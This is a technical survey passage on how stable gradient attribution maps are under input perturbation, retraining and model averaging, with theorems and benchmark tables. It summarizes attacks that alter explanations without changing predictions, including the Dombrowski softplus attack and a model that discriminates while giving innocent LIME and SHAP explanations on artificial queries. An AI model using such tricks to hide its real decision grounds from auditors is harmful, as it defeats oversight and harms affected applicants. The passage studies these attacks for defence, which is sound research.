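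Agarwal and colleagues assume instead that the gradient's length never exceeds some number $G$, and show that the smoothed gradient can change no faster than a limit proportional to $G/\sigma$. The assumption holds for the logits of a ReLU network because their gradient takes only finitely many values. For $f(x) = |x|$, the plain gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while the smoothed gradient has a slope of about $0.8/\sigma$ there.

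These limits are too weak to rule out realistic attacks. In a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by 8 of the 255 brightness steps moves the image a distance of about 12. With noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ and a probability as the output, the first theorem then allows the map to move by about 600. But the smoothed gradient of a probability is never longer than $0.8/\sigma = 4$, so two maps can never be more than 8 apart anyway. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when the image moves less than 0.16, which is about a tenth of a brightness step per value if the change is spread evenly. The limit based on $G$ has the same problem, since two maps can never differ by more than $2G$.

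Smoothed maps can be much more stable in practice than the bound guarantees. The plain gradient of the ripple function $x + 0.05\sin(40x)$ changes at a rate of up to 80. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound $G/\sigma$ on the smoothed gradient's rate of change is 30, but the actual rate never exceeds 0.03.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they compared each input's attribution with those of ten random points nearby and recorded the largest difference. The average of these differences approached zero as the number of noisy copies grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off at around 200 copies. This is a mild test because, as *Smoothed Geometry* points out, random sampling can easily miss the perturbation that an attacker would search for, especially in high-dimensional inputs such as images.

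### Attacks on smoothed maps

An attacker may want to change an explanation without changing the prediction, for instance to hide the real grounds for a decision. Plain gradients of ReLU networks make this easy. Sarpong and Commey explain that because the prediction is piecewise linear, its gradient is piecewise constant, so a small step across a boundary between pieces can change the explanation abruptly while barely changing the prediction.

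Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much control an attacker can have. They altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly until its map matched the map of a cat. Their attack searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

where the first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output still. Gradient descent on this quantity needs second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network. The researchers therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, during the search and then tested the finished image on the original network. They attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was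 around 0.001.

Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, softens these bends when $\beta$ is small, so one defence is to compute the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus in place of ReLU, with $\beta$ around 1. For a single ReLU unit, this is exactly SmoothGrad with bell-shaped, nearly Gaussian noise. For deeper networks, the researchers found only that the maps look alike. The softplus network needs one pass per map, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input.

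Both kinds of smoothing brought the maps of manipulated images back towards the originals. This test covered only attackers who didn't expect smoothing, so Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly. The manipulated maps ended up further from their targets than without smoothing, even though the changes to the images were as large or larger.

An attack can change a map a lot even when it misses the attacker's target. *Smoothed Geometry* measured the size of that change. Its experiments allowed changes of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps per pixel and aimed each attack at the type of map under test. The figures below are for an attack on the top-ranked pixels, averaged over the four strengths. A cosine distance of 0 means the map's direction didn't change.

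| Dataset | Cosine distance, plain gradient | Cosine distance, SmoothGrad | Rank correlation, plain gradient | Rank correlation, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Flower | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

SmoothGrad roughly halved the change in direction on ImageNet and Flower. On CIFAR-10 it hardly helped, and by rank correlation it did worse than the plain gradient. The experiments multiplied each gradient by the input, and the original and attacked inputs are nearly identical, so even the better results probably make both methods look slightly better than they are.

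Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found in *On Smoothed Explanations* that smoothed maps mainly resist attacks that add small numbers to pixels, and that attackers can still manipulate the maps by combining these additive changes with non-additive ones. The theorems give little protection here because they measure distance in pixel values. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel looks harmless but can be a very large change by that measure.

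*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* reduces each attribution map to its most important pixels, smooths the results, and certifies for each pixel whether its importance label is safe from perturbation. This gives a stronger guarantee and works with any attribution method, but the labels are less informative than attribution scores.

Nothing described so far protects against a model's own builder. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates when it scores real applicants but receives innocent-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, where it can behave differently. SmoothGrad may be open to the same attack because its noisy copies are also artificial inputs, far from ordinary photographs. Restricting the queries to realistic data would help, but adding independent Gaussian noise moves them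 further from it.

Another option is to make the model itself smoother. *Smoothed Geometry* did this with a training penalty on the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had an accuracy of 81.2%, and its plain gradients kept a rank correlation of 0.74 under the same attack, higher than either method achieved on the ordinary network. A competing penalty reached a correlation of 0.92, but accuracy was only 49.5%. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also finds that, across the literature, models trained to be robust tend to have robust explanations, while ordinary models need smoothing to get them. With a smoother model, the stable map describes the deployed model rather than a smoothed version of it, but this requires retraining and deploying a different model.

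### Sensitivity to the training data

A map can be stable under small input changes and still depend heavily on which examples the network was trained on. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied whether SmoothGrad reduces this dependence. They define stability error as the most that replacing one training example can change a map's expected distance from the average map over all training sets of a given size.

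They proved an upper bound on this error for plain gradients, proportional to $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ training examples. For SmoothGrad the bound is the same, multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(1+q)}$$

Here $\kappa$ depends on the size of the network's weights, and $q$ is a positive number that grows with the learning rate and the curvature of the training loss. The bound falls as $\sigma$ grows, but more slowly than $1/\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by 29% if $q = 1$, and by less if $q$ is larger. When $\sigma$ is below $\kappa$, the bound is worse than the one for plain gradients. The theorem also assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, which an ordinary ReLU network satisfies only if training averages the loss over random noise in the weights.

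The price is fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient of the same network. Ye and Farnia bound it by

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ again depends on the weights. This rises in proportion to $\sigma$. An upper bound that rises doesn't prove that the error itself does, so the trade-off also needs experimental support.

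A short calculation shows why smoothing can bring two models' maps together. Apply the function-value form of SmoothGrad to the difference between two models $f$ and $g$:

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla g_\sigma(x)\| \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\epsilon) - g(x+\epsilon))^2\big]}$$

If two models give similar outputs on the noisy copies, their smoothed gradients must also be similar, though their plain gradients can differ widely. Suppose one training run produces $x + 0.05\sin(40x)$ and another produces $x - 0.05\sin(40x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.1, but their gradients differ by up to 4. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ reduces that difference to about 0.001, and both smoothed gradients are then close to 1, the slope of the trend the models share.

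The two networks that predict default from different, strongly correlated balances can be written as $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. They agree on real borrowers but disagree on the noisy copies, because independent noise breaks the correlation. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and smoothing leaves both unchanged. Input smoothing thus removes disagreement about fluctuations finer than the noise but preserves disagreement about which features the models use. An average over models would hide more of this second kind of disagreement.

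### What happened on ImageNet

Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As $\sigma$ grew, the average distance between the two networks' maps fell consistently, while the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps rose. They saw the same trade-off when they trained ten networks, each on a separate part of ImageNet, and measured the scatter of the maps around their mean.

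They then compared maps by SSIM and by the Jaccard index of the 500 highest-scoring pixels, using 512 test images, with 100 noisy copies per image and noise of 15% of the pixel range. Some pairs of networks were trained on different sets of 500,000 images, and others differed in training recipe or architecture. Besides plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, they tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which produce coarse maps from one of the network's late layers. The table gives nine of their sixteen comparisons.

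| Networks compared | Attribution method | SSIM before → after smoothing | Top-500 Jaccard before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different data | Gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different data | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| ResNet50, different data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| ResNet50, different data | Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 → 0.886 | 0.127 → 0.221 |
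| ResNet50, different recipes | Gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.102 → 0.167 | 0.035 → 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

The overlap of the top pixels rose in all sixteen comparisons. SSIM rose in thirteen, fell in two and stayed the same in one. One fall was for Grad-CAM on different training data, where, according to Ye and Farnia, smoothing sometimes visibly changed one network's map but not the other's. The other fall was for Integrated Gradients on Swin-T, an image transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network. SSIM stayed the same for the plain gradients of that pair.

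Grad-CAM shows how much the choice of measure matters. Before smoothing, the two networks' maps had an SSIM of 0.872, which suggests close agreement, but a Jaccard index of 0.110, which means they shared only about 100 of their top 500 pixels. Two maps with broad blobs in roughly the same place can have a high SSIM even when their peaks are in different spots.

### From agreement to quality

The falling distance between maps is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because shrinking the scores also reduces that distance. Multiplying all of an attribution method's scores by 0.1 cuts the distance between two models' maps by 90% and puts each map at a distance from the original equal to 90% of the original's length. A plot of these two distances would appear to show stability improving and fidelity declining, although the maps would look the same as before when drawn at full contrast.

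Heavy smoothing shrinks gradients. For an output bounded by $F$, the smoothed gradient has norm at most $0.8F/\sigma$, so the distance between two models' maps goes to zero as $\sigma$ grows, even if the models are unrelated. The theorems on input changes and training data and the random-neighbour test by Agarwal and colleagues all use absolute distance.

The ranking of the top 500 pixels doesn't depend on scale, so shrinkage can't explain the gains on that measure. These gains suggest that smoothing does bring out something the networks share. SSIM is less reliable because two patches that are both almost black score close to 1, so a smoothing method can raise the average by darkening the background. Ye and Farnia found that agreement on both measures was highest at a well-chosen $\sigma$, whereas more noise always made agreement look better by absolute distance.

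Smoothing doubled the Jaccard index for plain gradients from 0.061 to 0.122 when the two networks were trained on different data. The networks shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and about 109 after it. Two random selections would share about 5, so the maps clearly have some signal in common. But nearly four fifths of one smoothed map's top 500 pixels are still missing from the other's. Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, which averaging more than 100 copies would reduce. Networks retrained with another seed also still disagree after SmoothGrad.

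It is also unclear how much of the shared signal comes from what the networks learned. Maps from two networks can agree because both networks respond to strong edges or to the middle of the picture. Comparing the maps of a trained and an untrained network would help separate these effects from learned behaviour.

Stability alone doesn't make an explanation good. In *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proved that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity to the input is a constant, which explains nothing. They also measured infidelity, the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how the output will respond to random perturbations.

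Infidelity changes the picture of what smoothing loses. With Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation $\sigma$, the attribution with the lowest error is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\,(f(x+\epsilon) - f(x))\big] = \nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

which is the exact SmoothGrad attribution at the same $\sigma$. For the ripple function at $x = 0$, the plain gradient is 3 and the smoothed one about 1. When the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.1, forecasts from the plain gradient have a typical error of 0.20, against 0.035 for the smoothed one. At 0.001 the order reverses, with errors of about 0.000002 and 0.002. So fidelity error in Ye and Farnia's sense measures distance from the best forecast of tiny changes. A map with a high fidelity error may be the more faithful one for larger changes.

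### Removing pixels and scrambling weights

For several years the best-known evidence against plain SmoothGrad was the remove-and-retrain benchmark of Hooker and colleagues. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, replaced the top-ranked share with a uniform colour in both training and test images, and trained a new network on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy indicated a better ranking. Retraining was meant to fix a problem with earlier tests, in which a network might fail simply because it had never seen blanked-out pixels.

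Plain SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking, while the squared version and VarGrad did much better. The large sampling error from averaging over 15 noisy copies of each input may partly explain this.

The test also has a deeper problem, which is that the retrained network isn't the one the attribution describes. If a network uses only savings, a correct attribution ranks savings first. A new network trained without savings can use the checking balance instead and lose almost no accuracy, so the benchmark marks the correct attribution as a failure. The benchmark is better at measuring which pixels hold information that no other pixels duplicate than which pixels the original network uses.

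The blanked-out pixels can also reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a gazelle, removing its top pixels leaves a gazelle-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognize. The network's accuracy then stays high, and the method gets a poor score. This would penalize the object-shaped maps that led Smilkov and colleagues to prefer SmoothGrad. It is hard to know how much this affected the original results, but those results are not a sound basis for preferring the squared versions today. In a later and broader evaluation, Ajalloeian and colleagues found that smoothed maps were better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others.

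*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed a more modest test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Ye and Farnia write that SmoothGrad passed, while Agarwal and colleagues cite the same work as showing that SmoothGrad may be unfaithful. Both could be true if SmoothGrad passed, because the test only detects maps that largely ignore the weights.

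The randomization check is most useful alongside a stability test, because a good map should change when the weights are randomized and stay much the same when the network is retrained on a fresh sample of similar data. Ye and Farnia note that nobody has yet analysed how $\sigma$ affects SmoothGrad's performance on the randomization check.

### Debugging and discovery

Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Debugging a misclassification requires fidelity to the particular network that made it, because an accident of training that affects the network's map may also have contributed to the error. Someone who uses a classifier to learn about the world needs stability. Ye and Farnia mention research that used saliency maps to find the regions of retinal photographs related to anaemia. If a fresh sample of patients would have moved the highlighted region,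 the map is poor evidence about anaemia.

This division is sensible, but a debugger needs fidelity to the plain gradient only when the fault involves tiny changes to the input. Stability is necessary for discovery, but it is not enough. Networks trained on different patients from the same clinic might all rely on a mark left by the clinic's camera, and smoothing could make that mark clearer in every map.

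## Averaging attributions over many models

Input smoothing cannot remove the disagreement between attributions from networks that rely on different features, so reducing it requires averaging over different models. Adding random noise to the weights of an existing network produces these models with the least compute. Training a path of good networks between two others takes more, and retraining from scratch many times takes the most.

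### Noise on the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, multiplied every weight of a trained network by its own random factor, computed an attribution for the altered copy, and averaged over $M$ such copies:

$$\hat\phi_{\mathrm{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi(f_{w\odot\eta_k},\,x), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $w$ is the list of trained weights and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. They found that 25 to 50 copies were enough. Their FusionGrad method also adds noise to the input. It runs ten noisy inputs through each of ten altered networks and averages the 100 attributions, with both noise levels at about half their usual values.

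The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the trained weights as one plausible setting among many that fit the data. Sampling those settings properly takes too much computation for a large network, so NoiseGrad uses a crude approximation. Bykov and colleagues found only slight differences between its maps and those from two more careful approximations.

The NoiseGrad paper recommends raising the noise level $\sigma$ until the network loses 5% of its accuracy margin over guessing. A ten-class network with an accuracy of 98.5% would fall to about 94%. This drop is deliberate, because the paper conjectures that SmoothGrad works by pushing some noisy inputs across the decision boundary, where gradients are steep, and that NoiseGrad moves the boundary towards the input instead. But a typical noisy copy of the network would then be too inaccurate to belong to a Rashomon set with a margin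 of one percentage point.

Their main test used handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so that the evidence for the class had to lie in the digit. The share of top-ranked pixels inside a box around the digit was 0.73 for plain gradients, 0.83 for SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for FusionGrad. A faithfulness score, which correlates the attributions of 32 pixels with the effect of blacking them out, rose only from 0.34 for plain gradients to 0.37 for FusionGrad. Sensitivity to small input changes fell much further, from 0.076 to 0.015, but by their definition it is an absolute distance, which shrinks when the scores do. On ImageNet, NoiseGrad located objects no better than SmoothGrad, while FusionGrad did better than both. (The faithfulness figures for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet match those for the digits to four decimals, which is probably a copying error.)

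None of these tests compares networks trained from different seeds, and there is reason to expect NoiseGrad to be of limited help in reducing the differences between their attributions. NoiseGrad multiplies weights by random factors, so a zero weight stays at zero. If a network has no connection from the checking balance, none of its NoiseGrad copies has one either. Because the copies are all variations on one network, they may miss the alternatives that retraining would produce.

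In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained with different random seeds. They added Gaussian noise to the first layer of small networks trained on financial data. On HELOC, a dataset on the credit risk of people with home equity credit lines, 20 perturbations of the first layer's biases raised the signed top-five agreement between networks from about 0.62 to 0.74 at roughly constant accuracy. Perturbing deeper layers mostly had no effect.

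Bias noise is closely related to SmoothGrad. The first layer computes $z = Wx + b$. Input noise $\epsilon$ changes this to $z + W\epsilon$, and bias noise $\delta$ changes it to $z + \delta$. All later steps are the same, including the final multiplication by $W^\top$ that turns a gradient at $z$ into a gradient at $x$. The two methods therefore differ only in the distribution of the shift in $z$. Like SmoothGrad, bias noise should average out small-scale fluctuations but leave larger differences between networks.

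As Ley and colleagues increased the noise, agreement could keep rising while accuracy fell, so they allowed accuracy to drop by at most 1% in their main comparison. Without such a limit, a user who tuned the noise for stability alone could end up averaging the explanations of networks that had lost much of their accuracy.

### Paths between two networks

Two networks trained from different seeds usually have very different weights, and the networks on the straight line between them tend to perform badly. Around 2018, researchers found that a curved path can often avoid this and keep the loss nearly constant all the way. Ley and colleagues used a curve with a single bend:

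$$w(t) = (1-t)^2\,\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The endpoints $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the weights of two networks, and $\theta$ is a third set of weights that controls how the curve between them bends. For each batch of training data, the algorithm draws a random $t$, computes the loss of the network at $t$, and adjusts the weights to lower it. After training, any $t$ gives a usable network with almost no extra computation. An average can then include many networks from the curve, and the combined method also adds weight noise to each.

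Halfway along the path, the weights are $\tfrac14\omega_1 + \tfrac12\theta + \tfrac14\omega_2$, so the bend contributes as much as both endpoints together. Ley and colleagues count such a path as two networks, which leaves out this third set of weights. They estimate that their faster version, which trains the endpoints and the bend at the same time, takes the same effort as two ordinary training runs.

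Paths cover a wider range of networks than weight noise does. But neighbouring networks on a path are still similar, and every network on the path depends on the same three sets of weights.

### Retraining from scratch

Independent retraining shows how much there is to average away. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks differed only in the random choices of training, and all reached a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image the researchers computed the mean map $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and then compared their lengths:

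$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

For plain gradients, this signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the part of the map that changed with the seed was about 70% larger than the part the networks shared. For some images, such as one of a golf ball, hand-picked networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

The ratio can be converted into a similarity between two networks' maps. If the maps are independent draws, their expected inner product is $\|\mu\|^2$, and each has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2$. The similarity is then about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$, where identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score 0. Because the mean of 30 unrelated maps is not exactly zero, even pure noise would give a ratio of about $\sqrt{1/30} = 0.18$. The similarities below correct for this by subtracting 1/30 from the squared ratio before converting it.

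| Method, on Imagenette | SNR, ResNet18 | Implied similarity, ResNet18 | SNR, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.589 | 0.24 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.31 | 0.577 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.681 | 0.30 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.10 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.49 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 0.85 | 3.171 |

Input smoothing did not help on these images, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the ratio for Integrated Gradients from 0.74 to 0.79 with ResNet18 and from 0.74 to 0.88 with ResNet101. Grad-CAM did best, but its standard form discards negative scores. This raises the ratio because the maps then share a positive average level, even when they highlight different places.

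SHAP's low ratios do not make it a bad method. Woerl and colleagues suggest that an attribution that tracks a network's features closely will also show the effects of the network's seed more clearly. SHAP and LIME may also have added their own sampling noise. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a study of explanations from repeatedly trained models, makes this point about LIME and therefore compares only explanations from the same method.

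In a separate experiment, starting every network from the same initial weights raised the ratio for plain gradients from 0.69 to 0.83. If the mean map stayed the same length, this removed only about 30% of the variance, and the rest came from other random choices in training, such as which examples went into each batch. In smaller networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, more channels per layer raised the ratio and more layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it the most.

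Woerl and colleagues call this variation noise because they want to learn about the data, and the seed is irrelevant to that. Hwang and colleagues observe that differences between retrained models may reflect real differences in how the models behave. Those differences matter to Alice because she wants to know why one particular network refused her.

Averaging $n$ independent networks multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt n$, or about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. Woerl and colleagues conclude that this raises all their values well above 1. This holds for plain gradients on ResNet18, where the ratio rises to about 3. Their lowest value, for SHAP on a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, was 0.25. After the correction for chance it is about 0.17, and averaging 30 networks would raise it to just under 1.

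### Same labels, unrelated gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that classifiers can make the same decisions and have unrelated gradients. For any classifier $H$ with two labels and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label as $H$ but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

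The proof builds this classifier from $g$. Where $H$ outputs $+1$, it shifts $g$ up by a constant until every value is positive, and where $H$ outputs $-1$, it shifts $g$ down until every value is negative. Neither shift changes the gradient. The shifted pieces no longer meet at the boundary, so inside a strip of half-width $\epsilon/2$ around it, the proof multiplies them by $2d(x)/\epsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. This factor falls from 1 at the edge of the strip to 0 at the boundary, which joins the pieces.

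Suppose $H$ refuses everyone with savings below €1,000, and $g$ depends only on loan duration. If Alice's savings are far below the limit, the gradient of the constructed classifier attributes the decision entirely to duration, although no change in duration would alter the decision.

The theorem is narrower than this example suggests. The two classifiers assign the same labels but can have very different scores, so the theorem does not contradict the result that models with similar outputs on noisy copies have similar smoothed gradients. It also concerns gradients at a distance from the boundary. With an accepted applicant as the baseline, the Integrated Gradients path would cross the strip, where the score changes steeply with savings, so the method would attribute part of the score change to savings. Above all, the theorem shows only what is possible, and experiments are needed to find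 out what training produces.

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the seed, and another 500 that each lacked a different training example. They drew 24 networks at random and compared the plain gradients of all 276 pairs on the same test points. On German Credit, two networks shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features, compared with 0.41 for random lists drawn from the 61 features. The Pearson correlation between their gradients across all features was 0.28.

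For comparison, one network's explanations of two different applicants shared 1.0 of their top five features. Changing the seed therefore altered an explanation almost as much as changing the applicant. On a dataset of brain recordings, two networks' explanations of the same recording shared slightly fewer of their top five features than one network's explanations of two different recordings. But on the Adult census data, which records people's incomes, explanations from networks with different seeds shared more than four of their top five features and correlated at 0.93. Instability on this scale depends on the dataset and training set-up. Removing a single training example reduced the correlation to 0.60 on German Credit and to 0.95 on Adult.

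For 57% of German Credit applicants, these 24 networks also did not all predict the same label, so the comparison mixes explanations of the same prediction with explanations of different predictions. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) avoids this problem. It fine-tunes 200 language models with different seeds, keeps those whose accuracy does not differ significantly, and explains only texts that all of them label alike. Its attribution method involves no sampling, so any remaining difference in the explanations comes from the models.

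### Averages and abstention

Black and colleagues then averaged the gradients of 5 to 20 networks towards the majority label. Across their datasets, this roughly doubled agreement on the main measures.

They also let the ensemble abstain. Each network votes for a label, and a two-sided binomial test checks whether the winning label's lead over the runner-up could easily have come from fair coin tosses. If the $p$-value exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the ensemble gives no answer. They prove that the ensemble gives an answer other than the training procedure's most common one with probability at most $\alpha$.

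At $\alpha = 0.05$ with two labels, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a $p$-value of $2/2^5 = 0.0625$. Ten networks need a vote of at least 9 to 1, and twenty need at least 15 to 5. With twenty networks, the ensembles abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in the six other datasets. Whenever two ensembles both returned a label, the labels matched. Among German Credit applicants, the abstention rate was 20.5% for the young and 13.0% for the old.

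Abstention also made the averaged attributions agree more, especially on German Credit. Part of this gain comes from dropping the contested applicants from the comparison. The test for abstaining uses only the networks' predicted labels, which the theorem shows can reveal little about their gradients. An applicant whom all twenty networks refuse therefore passes, even if each network refuses for a different reason.

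### Four networks with and without extra sampling

Ley and colleagues compared sources of models that require little computation with those that require a lot. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in the seed for the initial weights. They measured how often two explanations had the same top five features with the same signs. This is a strict test, because one changed feature or reversed sign counts as a failure. The table gives the results for SmoothGrad attributions. Every column after the first uses four trained networks per average.

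| Dataset (number of features) | Two single networks | Plain averages | With weight noise | With paths | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (23) | 6% | 25% | 43% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit (70) | 1% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Adult (6) | 29% | 48% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| Default Credit (90) | 0% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 57% | 75% | 76% | 82% | 83% |

Averaging helped in every case, and extra sampling around the same four networks helped further. On HELOC, the combined method more than doubled the success rate of plain averages. With plain gradients on HELOC, the combined method with two networks matched 12 separately trained networks, at a success rate of about 40%. The gains are less consistent for other attribution methods. With a fast version of SHAP on German Credit, paths did worse than plain averages (22% versus 27%).

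For datasets with many features, even the best averages usually failed the test. In the Default Credit data, another such ensemble would still give an applicant a different signed top five features in 89% of cases.

These networks may disagree more than the ones a careful lender would deploy. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting, because they wanted explanations to vary. Their German Credit networks were right on 93% of the training data but only 73% of the test data. Some of the differences between seeds probably come from overfitting to a sample of about 800 borrowers.

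### The floor under the variance

The extra sampling can be cheap because it leaves some of the variance in place. Let each of $M$ models give a feature a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two of these scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus all the covariances, so the mean has variance

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\big(M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

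As $M$ grows, the variance of the average approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. The correlation comes from randomness the models share, and averaging cannot remove the variance this causes. For example, noisy copies of one network share its seed, and networks retrained on one sample of borrowers share that sample.

The earlier example of explainer reruns, whose variance could not fall below 6, corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\rho = 0.6$. With these values, averaging 400 noisy copies of one network leaves a variance of 6.01. If the 400 copies come from four independently trained networks, 100 from each, the variance is $6.04/4 = 1.51$. At that point, adding more networks reduces the variance much more than adding more copies of each.

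For retrained networks, $\rho$ is zero if repeating the experiment changes only the seeds, but positive if it also draws a new training sample. In the partial dependence curves of Heiß and colleagues, averaging five cross-validation models reduced the variance from 0.0862 to 0.0460. If each of the five varied as much as a single model, $\rho$ was about 0.42, and averaging more models with the same correlation could not have brought the variance below about 0.036.

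At the other extreme, changing the seed may have no effect. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* notes that boosted trees are identical across seeds unless training uses random subsets of the rows and columns. Averaging over seeds would then average identical attributions, with $\rho = 1$, and we would learn nothing from their agreement about other, equally good models.

### Why averages agree

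Agreement between averages follows a formula of its own. For one applicant, write network $k$'s list of scores as $a_k = s + e_k$, where $s$ is the mean list over all seeds and $e_k$ is that network's departure from it. Let $S$ and $E$ be the variances of these two parts across the features. If the departures of different networks are independent, two single networks correlate at $r = S/(S+E)$. Averaging $M$ networks leaves $S$ alone and divides $E$ by $M$. Two such averages, built from separate sets of networks, therefore correlate at

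$$r_M = \frac{S}{S + E/M} = \frac{Mr}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. Here $r$ compares two lists feature by feature, whereas $\rho$ described one feature's score over repeated draws.

| Correlation of single networks | Averages of 5 | Averages of 15 | Averages of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
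| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 0.28 (German Credit) | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.83 (Taiwanese credit defaults) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For the German Credit networks that shared little more than one top-five feature, attributions averaged over 15 networks should thus correlate at about 0.85, although those of any two individual networks still correlate at 0.28. Black and colleagues describe similarity as rising linearly with ensemble size, but by this formula it must rise steeply at first and then flatten.

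Any positive $r$ produces agreement close to 1 if the ensemble is large enough. Convergence shows that $s$ is not flat, so the training procedure has some tendency to favour certain features, but it is not evidence that individual models rely on the same ones. Suppose that 70% of networks rely only on the first of ten features and 30% only on the second. The attributions of two random networks correlate at 0.53 on average, and two averages of 15 networks correlate at about 0.94. Both averages give the features roughly 0.7 and 0.3 of the credit, a split that no network in either ensemble uses. The averaging method would look very stable, and a user could easily mistake the result for a description of a typical network.

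*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that, on simulated data, the relative variation of averaged scores fell towards 1% at about 25 models. Another of its experiments compared 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, using the same test set. The order of importance was unstable from model to model for 23% of feature pairs, and for the worst pair the two orders were close to equally likely. Letting the test set vary as well raised the share of unstable pairs to 37%, so a comparison without a fixed test set would have overstated the disagreement between models.

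A report of high agreement between averages should therefore include $r$ for single models, which averaging cannot inflate. If the lender deploys the whole ensemble, whether the average attribution explains the ensemble is a separate question.

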